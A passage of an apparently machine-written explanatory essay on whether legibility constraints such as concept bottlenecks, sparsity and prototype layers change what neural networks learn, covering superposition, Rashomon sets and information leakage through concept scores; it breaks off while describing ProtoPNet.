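# Does imposing legible structure on a network change what it learns?

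## What a network learns and what a legibility constraint asks of it

Interpretable-by-design neural networks have limits on their architecture or training, called legibility constraints, that are meant to let people read what the network computes. People can't read an ordinary network this way, because its builders choose the data and the training procedure, but training sets millions or billions of numbers that nobody has labelled. Some constraints force every prediction through a set of named concepts. Others make the network compare each input with stored examples, or keep only a few of its units or connections in use. Researchers disagree about what these constraints do. A constraint might change what the network learns, or it might leave the computation as it was and add a readable layer on top, which would mislead anyone who used it to predict the network's behaviour.

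### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of units. Each unit computes a single number. It multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and usually passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

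Take the absolute value function, |x|, which Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use as a test case. Two hidden units are enough to compute it:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), output = h₁ + h₂

An input of 0.5 produces the hidden values (0.5, 0), and −0.5 produces (0, 0.5). Both give an output of 0.5. The pair of hidden values is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A training algorithm can find such weights without a human designer. It combines the network's errors on a set of examples into one number, the training loss, which here could be the average squared difference between the output and the right answer. It then repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The network described here, which handles positive and negative inputs symmetrically, has a loss of zero.

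So does the following one, provided that all the training examples lie between −1 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x + 1), output = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1

The representation of 0.5 is now (0.5, 1.5). This shifted network gives the same outputs as the mirrored one on the training range, but at x = −2 the mirrored network returns 2 and the shifted one returns 1.

Lehman and Stanley argue that loss alone doesn't determine which representation a network learns, and they tested how the representation affects further training. They built networks by hand to capture the symmetry of |x|, trained others from scratch, and then trained both kinds further on only one half of the input range. The networks trained from scratch forgot much more of the other half. But the updates broke the hand-built networks' symmetry when the new target slope was too far from the old one.

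### Why single units rarely mean one thing

A person can say what each hidden unit stands for in a network with two of them, but usually not in a large network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require that changing a polysemantic unit's activity changes the network's behaviour for each of the unrelated concepts. A monosemantic unit responds to one recognisable property of the input, called a feature.

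The leading explanation comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who note that clean units seem to be rare in large language models. A network can give each feature a direction in the space of unit activities, rather than a unit of its own, and let the directions overlap. It then stores more features than it has dimensions, and this is superposition. Their toy network squeezes a list of features x into a smaller hidden layer and tries to recover the list from it:

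h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Suppose that three features have to share two hidden units: the text contains a city name, a date, or a piece of code. If the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. A city name sets the hidden units to (1, 0), a date to (−0.5, 0.87) and code to (−0.5, −0.87). To recover the features, the network measures how far the hidden values point in each of the three directions, and ReLU deletes whatever is negative. With the bias at zero, this happens:

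| Present in the text | Hidden units | Recovered (city, date, code) |
|---|---|---|
| City name | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| City name and date | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| City name, date and code | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered exactly. The city name, for example, produces −0.5 in the other two directions, and ReLU removes it. Two features that occur together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. Whether this interference is acceptable depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability p and has the value 1 when present. The triangle's expected squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. A network that gives city names and dates a unit each, and always outputs the average value for code, has an expected error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and the triangle's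 is lower when features are rarer than that.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same kind of shift in networks they trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

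In the triangle, the first hidden unit has a value of 1 for a city name and −0.5 for a date or code. The second is zero for city names, positive for dates and negative for code. Neither unit can be labelled with a single feature, although each feature has a definite direction. Overlap lets the network store three features in two units, which is also why banning it might reduce the network's capability.

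It is less certain how far the toy case applies to large language models, for which Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that polysemantic units can arise even when there are enough units for all the features. Removing the pressure to overlap therefore does not guarantee that each unit will represent a single feature.

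### One task, many networks

Like the two networks for |x|, other networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the whole set of solutions for networks without nonlinear functions. With one hidden layer, such a network computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, and its hidden representation is h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every possible input but changes the hidden representation to Qh. In a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues used this freedom to choose weights that have the lowest possible error and arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant.

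Some requirements narrow the choice. The optimal solutions with the smallest weights all share one pattern of similarity between inputs, and that pattern depends on the task. Robustness to random changes in the weights also forces the representation to follow the task, but robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data do not. Even the smallest-weight solutions leave the hidden layer free to rotate, so a single unit still has no particular meaning. A constraint meant to make units readable therefore has to apply to the units themselves. The exact results hold for two-layer linear networks, though simulations showed the same principles in nonlinear ones.

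Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two nonlinear networks that draw an identical picture of a skull but differ internally. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input, and one can view the activity of each hidden unit as a picture too. One network came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred images over many generations. The other was trained to reproduce the finished skull by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. Changing a particular weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opened the skull's mouth, whereas changes to the gradient-trained network tended to distort the image incoherently. This is one small domain, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that gradient descent always produces this result.

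In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman called the abundance of good models the Rashomon effect. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines the Rashomon set as the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's. Neural networks in the same Rashomon set can perform equally well but differ internally.

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a large set contains neighbourhoods of similar functions, and that the neighbourhood of a complicated function usually includes a simpler one that behaves almost the same. A large set therefore probably contains a readable model that performs almost as well as the best. Rudin saw this in practice when predicting manhole fires in New York, where elaborate methods did no better than plain logistic regression. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine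 Learning Models* (2019) treats such ties between methods as a sign that the set may be large and that searching it for a readable model may be worthwhile.

Rudin notes that large Rashomon sets come from noise in the data, so the effect may be weaker where the input determines the answer, as when a photograph contains a chair. Rudin puts vision and language, the fields where neural networks dominate, in this class. But this argument concerns models that give different answers with the same overall error. Networks can also give the same answers by different means, as in the elephant and skull examples, even when the data contain no noise. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) provides some direct evidence that the Rashomon set includes constrained vision networks. It reports that networks built for case-based reasoning or disentangled features matched the accuracy of their unconstrained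 versions.

A legibility constraint filters these solutions. If some good ones remain, the network can become readable without losing accuracy, but if none do, accuracy has to fall. Even when good readable solutions exist, training may not reach them, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* concedes that they may be hard to find. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, go further than most and argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. An argument that good solutions exist cannot establish whether a particular design loses accuracy, which has to be tested by training it.

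### What the constraints demand

Barbiero and colleagues list three requirements for a readable model. Its concepts must mean what the user takes them to mean. The concepts must determine the output, so if the model calls something an apple because it is small and round, a new background should not change the answer. The user must also be able to follow how the concepts combine, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions even if each condition is clear.

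Four families of design try to meet these demands. A concept bottleneck makes the network predict human-named variables and then compute its answer from them. A prototype network compares the input, or parts of it, with stored vectors tied to training examples, and bases its answer on the similarities. Designs with sparse activations let only a few units fire on any one input, in the hope that each unit will take on a single meaning. Designs with sparse weights fix most connections at zero, so that each unit is linked to only a few others. In the sparsest models that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Only the concept bottleneck starts from named variables. In a sparse network, a person still has to work out what each unit stands for, but has fewer units or connections to trace.

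Post-hoc interpretation explains a network after training, without changing how it is trained. A typical tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the values in a hidden layer. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object that a probe shows what information is present but not what the network uses, since it can perfectly predict a property that has no influence on the output. They also argue that even a correct post-hoc explanation describes an arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, the equally accurate networks that training could have produced, and that another member could have a contradictory explanation. They propose fixing the list of concepts before training so that every run has to use it. They built a language model this way, so they are a party to the dispute.

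The objection about presence and use has less force against post-hoc methods that intervene on the network and observe the output. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) grant this in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, but find the results so fine-grained that they are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. Their survey distinguishes intrinsic from post-hoc interpretability by causal role. A design is intrinsically interpretable if the network computes its output through the readable parts, so that changing them changes the output. Some designs blur this distinction by adding a side channel around the readable parts to recover accuracy.

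### Three possible outcomes

Suppose that a constrained network performs as well as an ordinary one. Any of three things may have happened.

1. **The network computes something different.** The constraint has pushed training towards another solution. Had it turned the shifted network for |x| into the mirrored one, no answer on the training range would have changed, but the answer at −2 would have gone from 1 to 2.

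2. **The network computes the same thing in a readable form.** In a linear network, a well-chosen Q can line up hidden units with features and alter no output whatever.

3. **The network computes the same thing behind a readable surface.** Picture the shifted network with two extra units, labelled "distance right of zero" and "distance left of zero". Their values are correct, yet the output still comes from 2h₁ − h₂ + 1.

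In practice, a legibility constraint can have mixed results. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes an activation function, the softmax linear unit, that made more units monosemantic but made others harder to interpret. Whether two networks have learned "the same thing" also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared, since they may follow the same method but spread it over their units differently.

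A test of whether a constraint changes a network's computation needs an unconstrained network for comparison. The two should have equal loss, because a weaker network may be simpler inside only because it does less. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues therefore compared sparse and dense language models with similar loss on Python code. They looked at circuits, the units and connections that carry out one task. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

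Networks with equal loss can still give different answers, however, so the comparison has to cover both outputs and internals. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) calls similarity of outputs functional and similarity of internals representational. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats representational similarity as the extreme case in which the task is to reconstruct the input, so a match there carries over to every task derived from the input. Two networks that match on only a single task may have discarded different details of the input. If their outputs diverge on unfamiliar inputs, they compute different things, but if the outputs agree, any of the three outcomes is still possible.

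Interventions can show whether a network uses its readable parts. One changes a readable part and checks whether the output changes as the reading predicts. In the network with the two decorative units, changing those units would not affect the output. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues froze every unit outside a circuit at its average value, and the model could still do the task. When they removed the circuit and kept the rest, performance collapsed. They also used their reading of one circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The sparse model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar capability, which weakly suggests that the dense models use a similar method. Madsen and colleagues' definition of a faithful explanation requires that the altered state be one that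 training prepared the network for. Otherwise the test only shows how the network extrapolates.

A part can pass every such test and still encode information missing from its label. Madsen and colleagues imagine a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Changing it would have exactly the predicted effect on the output, but the label would still be incomplete, a fault known as leakage. A probe is the right tool for detecting leakage, because it can test whether the readable part alone predicts things its label doesn't cover. Only an intervention can show whether the network uses that extra information.

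## Concept bottlenecks and the information that leaks through them

Most of what researchers know about leakage comes from concept bottlenecks. Early versions fell behind ordinary neural networks in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with a recipe that can turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck. They resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and added a loss term that pushed each unit towards its concept. The network then has two parts:

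ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part, g, turns an image x into a list of concept scores ĉ. The second part, f, predicts a label ŷ from those scores alone. Each training example consists of an image, its true label y and the true concept values c, which people have to supply. After training, the network needs only the image.

One loss measures mistakes about the label and another measures mistakes about the concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training on them:

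- Independent training fits g to the true concepts and separately fits f to predict the label from the true concepts. Only after training does f receive g's scores.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's scores.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising label loss + λ × concept loss, where λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary training.

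### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. In the first, the network graded the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the second, it identified 200 species in 11,788 photographs of birds, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | Knee error (root mean square, in grades) | Birds misidentified |
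|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network, concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On knees the bottleneck cost no accuracy, and the sequential version matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. To see why a bottleneck might help, Koh and colleagues analysed a simple linear case with k concepts, d input dimensions, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the label. With many training examples, the independent bottleneck's excess error, as a fraction of the ordinary model's, is at most

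((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions, and concepts a tenth as noisy as the label, the bound is 0.1, so a short list of reliable concepts can make learning much easier.

On birds, the bottleneck raised the error rate by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two methods. The ordinary network in the table had an equally narrow layer, so narrowness doesn't explain the increase. The network in the last row also learned to predict the attributes, but its species prediction didn't have to pass through them, and it made the fewest errors. So the attribute labels probably helped, and the extra errors came from making the species prediction depend on the predicted attributes.

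Training on concepts also changed what people could read from the network. A linear probe on the ordinary network got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, while the bottlenecks' own units got about 3% wrong. The bottlenecks were also more accurate on images with misleading backgrounds. These results show that information about the named concepts became easier to find, but they don't show what else the units for those concepts encode.

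### Correcting a concept by hand

The main attraction of the design is that a person can correct the predicted concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, she can change that score, and f computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their recorded true values. On knees, correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes (one group, for example, covers wing colour).

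The bird result is weaker evidence than it looks because Koh and colleagues had cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote, which gave every bird of a species the same attributes in the training data. *Universality and Hidden Information in Concept Bottleneck*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls the improvement unsurprising given such a trivial link between concepts and species. The knee data are a better test because patients with the same grade can have different concept values.

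Correcting the predicted concepts worked best on the independent bottleneck, whose second part had been trained on true concepts. It did slightly worse before any correction, but had the lowest error of the three once all ten knee concepts were corrected. In a joint knee model with λ at only 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the second part of that network had learned to use scores that didn't measure the concepts they were named after.

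### How a score can carry more than its name

Suppose a network has to tell crows from ravens and its only concept is "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so a classifier given only the true value of the concept could do no better than chance. Now suppose g gives every crow a score of 0.97 and every raven 0.91.

1. Both scores round to "present", so the network's concept accuracy is perfect.
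2. The second part of the network receives the scores themselves. It can learn to answer "crow" above 0.94 and "raven" below.
3. It now identifies every bird correctly. Its explanation for a crow is that the bird has black wings, which is just as true of a raven.

Joint training encourages this leakage. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so a score of 0.97 gives a loss of 0.03 and a score of 0.91 gives a loss of 0.09. Scoring one species 0.97 and the other 0.91, instead of scoring every bird 0.97, therefore adds about 0.03 to the average concept loss. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept loss by λ = 0.01 for birds, which reduces the increase to 0.0003. If the scores didn't separate the two species, the network would have to guess between them, giving a label loss of 0.69.

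The example also shows how leakage can spoil corrections. Someone who correctly confirms that a raven has black wings might raise the black-wing score from 0.91 to 0.97, and the network would then misclassify the bird as a crow. Real corrections carry a similar risk, because the bird classifiers of Koh and colleagues take unbounded scores, which have no natural value for "certainly present". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data, which may be quite different from the score the network would have given that particular bird.

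### Leakage without an incentive

Sequential training does not prevent this, even though g never receives the labels. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) had a network decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even. Its two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and gave no information about the answer. Half the remaining digits were odd, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

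The extra accuracy came from the concept scores. Each score depends on how far an image lies from g's boundary for the concept, so it also contains information about where the image lies relative to the others. The "is a 4" scores correlated with position along the main direction of variation in the images (−0.72), and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries leaked too. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) ran a version of the digit test and got 67% accuracy with raw scores and 50.5% with rounded ones.

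Leakage grows when the list of concepts lacks one the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive, but gave the network concepts for the signs of only the first two. When those signs agree, they determine the answer, and when they differ, either answer is equally likely. The best possible score using only those two signs is therefore an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) A jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999. Each of its two units also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare, unnamed unit didn't reliably fix this, because in some runs it didn't learn the missing concept.

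These are artificial tasks, but Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same effect in the knee X-rays when they trained bottlenecks with a single concept. For one of the ten concepts, a predictor given the concept's true value had an error of 0.80 grades. The joint bottleneck trained with only that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as its 0.42 with all ten. The sequential and independent bottlenecks had errors of 0.75 and 0.79, close to that of the predictor given the true value. Sequential training can leak information, as the digit tasks show, but on this real task it leaked far less than joint training.

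Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels in a photograph that a concept score is most sensitive to. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird instead of just the wing, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened in independent bottlenecks as well as joint ones, so pressure to predict the label cannot be the whole cause. A network might recognise the species from its general appearance and infer the wing pattern from that. Its wing-pattern score would then be accurate for the birds it trained on but wrong for an unusual bird with different wings.

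Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that saliency methods may suit these networks badly. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) raises a different objection, that the bird labels may be the problem. Every bird of a species gets the same attributes, even if its wing is out of sight, so a network can predict them well by recognising the species. Testing whether the design itself is at fault requires data in which annotators mark what is visible in each image.

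### Measuring the leak

Leakage has a precise definition in information theory. The mutual information I(A;B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, usually in bits. Write C_i for the true value of concept i, Ĉ_i for the network's representation of it, and Y for the label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two kinds of leakage:

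Task leakage: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j), where j is a different concept

In the crow and raven example, the true concept is always "present", so I(C;Y) is zero. The score identifies the species, so I(Ĉ;Y) is one bit if the two species are equally common. The three-number task shows inter-concept leakage, because a unit named after one number also encodes the sign of another.

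Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so several groups have built estimates. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. The second classifier's advantage estimates

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

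where H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. They tested this on synthetic data in which they controlled the leakage, and the estimate fell as leakage fell in nearly every setting. It was usually higher with 50 concepts than with 200, perhaps because a short list leaves more for the scores to smuggle through. But the estimate also depended on the type of classifier, and it was sometimes negative, which is impossible for real leakage. It is safer for comparing models than for stating how much any one of them leaks.

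In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested for leakage by checking whether the network's versions of the concepts predicted the label better than the true values did. They started with the concepts that should be least predictive of the label and repeated the check as they added more. They applied this and other measures to bottlenecks whose concept labels came from a vision-language model instead of people. Concept accuracy and concept quality were not strongly correlated, so a developer who reports only concept accuracy has not ruled out leakage.

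A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured the extra information about the label in each predicted concept, with one training run per design. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, while an energy-based design, which rates how well labels and concepts fit together, scored 0.002. The energy-based design scored low because it predicts the label from the image without using the concepts. This is a residual path, a route to the output that bypasses the readable variables. A leakage score therefore needs an accompanying test of whether the network uses its concepts.

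### Nothing in the objective removes extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss falls when a unit predicts its concept but doesn't penalize the unit for encoding anything else, so in principle a unit could encode the entire image and still have a perfect concept loss. In statistical terms, the objective makes each unit *sufficient* for its concept, meaning that it keeps all the information about the concept, while a true bottleneck would also make it *minimal*, meaning that it keeps no other information.

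They measured how much extra information the units keep by leaving some known properties off the concept list. They then calculated what percentage of the uncertainty about those properties the concept layer removed, beyond what the listed concepts already removed. They did this for task-relevant properties in five image datasets. In each cell below, the first figure is that percentage and the second is task accuracy. The last column shows results with a penalty on extra information, which they propose as a remedy.

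| Dataset | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | Concept embeddings | Bottleneck with strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shapes) | 35.0 / 100.0 | 28.1 / 99.9 | 43.2 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (shapes in coloured rooms) | 45.5 / 100.0 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 15.8 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 19.8 / 72.1 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 / 77.4 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.9 / 77.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
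| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5 / 91.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 | 1.1 / 90.7 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

The first two columns show whether the constraint changes what a network represents. On Shapes3D, the ordinary bottleneck removed more than half of the unlisted information, so it changed the representation. On birds and animals it removed almost none, although there was little to remove. On MPI3D it removed only a fifth. The named concepts became readable in every case, but the network often still carried much of the information it would have carried without the constraint.

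Networks can also keep information that is no use for the task. In Shapes3D, the orientation of the scene is unrelated to an object's shape, yet the bottleneck layer reduced uncertainty about the orientation by about 21%, compared with 43% for the ordinary network. As in the digit test, information got through even though training did not reward keeping it.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the second part of the network receives it. Researchers call the rounded scores hard concepts and the unrounded ones soft concepts. A crow and a raven with scores of 0.97 and 0.91 would then both have a score of 1. Lockhart and colleagues trained a bottleneck on artificial data whose one concept was unrelated to the label. It reached 86% accuracy with soft scores but did no better than chance with hard ones.

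Rounding concepts to yes or no does not always stop leakage. Each yes-or-no answer places an image on one side of a boundary, and enough answers locate it fairly well. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts carried more information about the digits than one might expect. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that irrelevant hard concepts can leak information.

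Rounding also discards information about how uncertain the network is about a concept. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one class consists of points whose concept is ambiguous, so uncertainty about the concept helps identify the class. Rounding lowered accuracy to 52%. They then used Monte Carlo dropout, running the network many times with random units switched off, rounding each result and averaging the votes. This raised accuracy to 95%, while accuracy stayed at chance on the data where the concept was irrelevant. The method made no difference on the handwritten digits.

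The bigger problem with hard concepts is that the model loses accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) found in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training on soft scores improves label predictions but corrupts the concepts and makes corrections less effective. They kept the concepts hard, let the prediction of each concept depend on the others, and added a side channel of unnamed variables to supply what the list lacks. They report that the side channel raised accuracy without harming the concepts or the corrections.

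*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* questions this, arguing that a side channel sacrifices both interpretability and the ability to intervene. Koh and colleagues had already seen the difficulty with intervention. If a radiologist marks the bone spur concept as absent, the side channel may still pass information about the spur to the final prediction.

Almudévar and colleagues instead penalise the extra information. During training, a small function predicts each unit's value from the true concept alone, and a penalty grows with the squared difference between that prediction and the value computed from the image. The prediction is the same for any two birds with black wings, so the penalty pulls their computed values together. This reduces I(Z_i; X | C_i), the information that unit Z_i carries about the image X beyond its concept C_i.

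Removing unlisted information can reduce accuracy, as the last column of the table shows. On MPI3D, the strong penalty removed all the unlisted information that Almudévar and colleagues measured, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The listed concepts there contain little information about an object's shape, so the ordinary bottleneck must have got nearly all its accuracy from information outside them. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this fall shouldn't count against the method, because the concepts never justified the lost accuracy. On birds, a weaker penalty didn't reduce accuracy but left most of the unlisted information in place, and on CIFAR-10 even the strong penalty removed very little. Almudévar and colleagues concede that complete removal is hard for varied images.

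Concept embeddings represent each concept as a vector, a list of numbers, instead of a single score. The network computes one vector for the concept's presence and another for its absence, and passes on a mixture weighted by the concept's probability. A person corrects the concept by selecting one of the two vectors. Both vectors depend on the image, so they can carry much information besides the concept. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) reports that this design performs as well as ordinary networks or better, and improves more than standard bottlenecks when people correct its concepts. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) found that joint bottlenecks could predict concepts more accurately than embeddings but generally did no better on the task.

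Embeddings sometimes leak more than an ordinary bottleneck. *Measuring What Matters* found about twice as much leakage from them. Almudévar and colleagues found that embeddings kept much more unlisted information on MPI3D and CIFAR-10, even more than the ordinary network, but not on the other three datasets. Embeddings are a risky choice for a developer who wants clean concepts, but they show that leakage and effective correction can coexist, which is where the argument for tolerating leakage starts.

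### When leakage may be needed

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-wrote *Concept Embedding Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage makes these models impractical. A strict bottleneck can be fully accurate only if its concept list is complete, meaning that once the concepts are known, the image says nothing more about the label:

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

In practice, concept lists are rarely complete, because they are expensive to compile and nobody knows in advance every concept a task will need. A list of animal traits that omits "scales", for example, makes it hard to recognise a reptile. The missing information must then reach the output by another route, or the model will make mistakes. If users won't accept a large loss of accuracy, some leakage is necessary.

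The argument doesn't cover every leak. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part for the concept, C̄_i, and a remainder, R_i, that satisfy two conditions. The remainders together (R) must supply what the listed concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

And what concept i contributes to the answer must sit in C̄_i, the part that a correction changes:

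I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_₋ᵢ)

where the subscript −i means "all the other concepts". The raven's score fails the second condition, because a correction overwrites the concept and the hidden species signal together.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the loss. The network predicts the label a second time with every concept set to its true value, and the new term penalises its errors. Under stated assumptions, minimising this term is equivalent to meeting the first condition. The only support for the second condition is a hypothesis that networks favour simple solutions and that using the corrected value directly is simpler than encoding the concept again elsewhere.

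Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird task with only 22 of the 112 attributes, comparing a strict independent bottleneck with a leaky model that had the same 22 named units plus 500 unnamed ones and was trained with the extra loss term. The strict model identified 47.6% of the birds and the leaky one 73.3%, while their concepts were about equally accurate (AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937). Correcting concepts by hand improved the leaky model too, which it had not done when the model was trained without the extra term. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as for two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starting points (4.5).

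This is good evidence against the claim that leakage always ruins correction, but much weaker evidence that the leaky model is just as interpretable. The extra 26 percentage points of accuracy can only have come from information outside the 22 attributes, and that information is unlabeled. The weight comparison doesn't settle this, because 500 small weights can together have more effect than five large ones. Switching off the unnamed units and counting how many answers change would be a more direct test.

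Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, no model can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. But with hard concepts and no side channel, the listed concepts determine the model's answer, even if they don't determine the right species. A user can therefore trace how the model made a mistake, even if it makes many. In the leaky model, the same 22 attributes can lead to different answers for reasons nobody has named.

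If the extra information stays in the 500 unnamed units, "black wings" can still mean black wings, and the explanation is accurate but incomplete. The name becomes misleading when that information gets into the named unit, as with the raven. The definition of benign leakage captures this difference well, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects that estimating its second condition will often be intractable in large representations, and asks researchers to develop ways of measuring benign leakage. Until they do, developers who aim for benign leakage can't easily confirm that they have achieved it.

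Successful corrections cannot confirm it either. In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with only the label loss and the extra term, without a concept loss, and chose some of its units to stand for concepts. Setting those units to the true values improved the network's answers, but without correction the units detected their concepts with an AUC of only about 0.81. The network had learned to use concept values supplied to it, which is a different skill from recognising the concepts in an image.

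Leaked information may also include shortcuts, which are accidental patterns in the training data that stop working elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this objection as legitimate but sets it aside, pointing out that all neural networks can learn shortcuts, not just concept models. But one reason for using a concept bottleneck is to expose shortcuts. A hospital could accept benign leakage in a model that helps a radiologist grade knees, provided that corrections work. If it wanted to know whether the grade depended on which scanner took the X-ray, checking the ten named concepts might not be enough, because they could all look normal while the unnamed units carried information about the scanner.

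## Prototype layers and the gap between network similarity and human similarity

Unlike a concept bottleneck, a prototype network doesn't need people to choose and label concepts. It explains a prediction by matching part of the input photograph to a similar part of a training photograph. The user can't be misled by a concept's name, but has to work out how the two parts are alike, and the network may have matched them for some other reason.

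### How ProtoPNet identifies a bird

Most later designs build on ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, tested on the same 200 bird species as the concept bottlenecks. Training uses only species labels. A trained ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in three steps:

1. An ordinary image network, called the backbone, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. Each vector, or patch, describes the image around one position.
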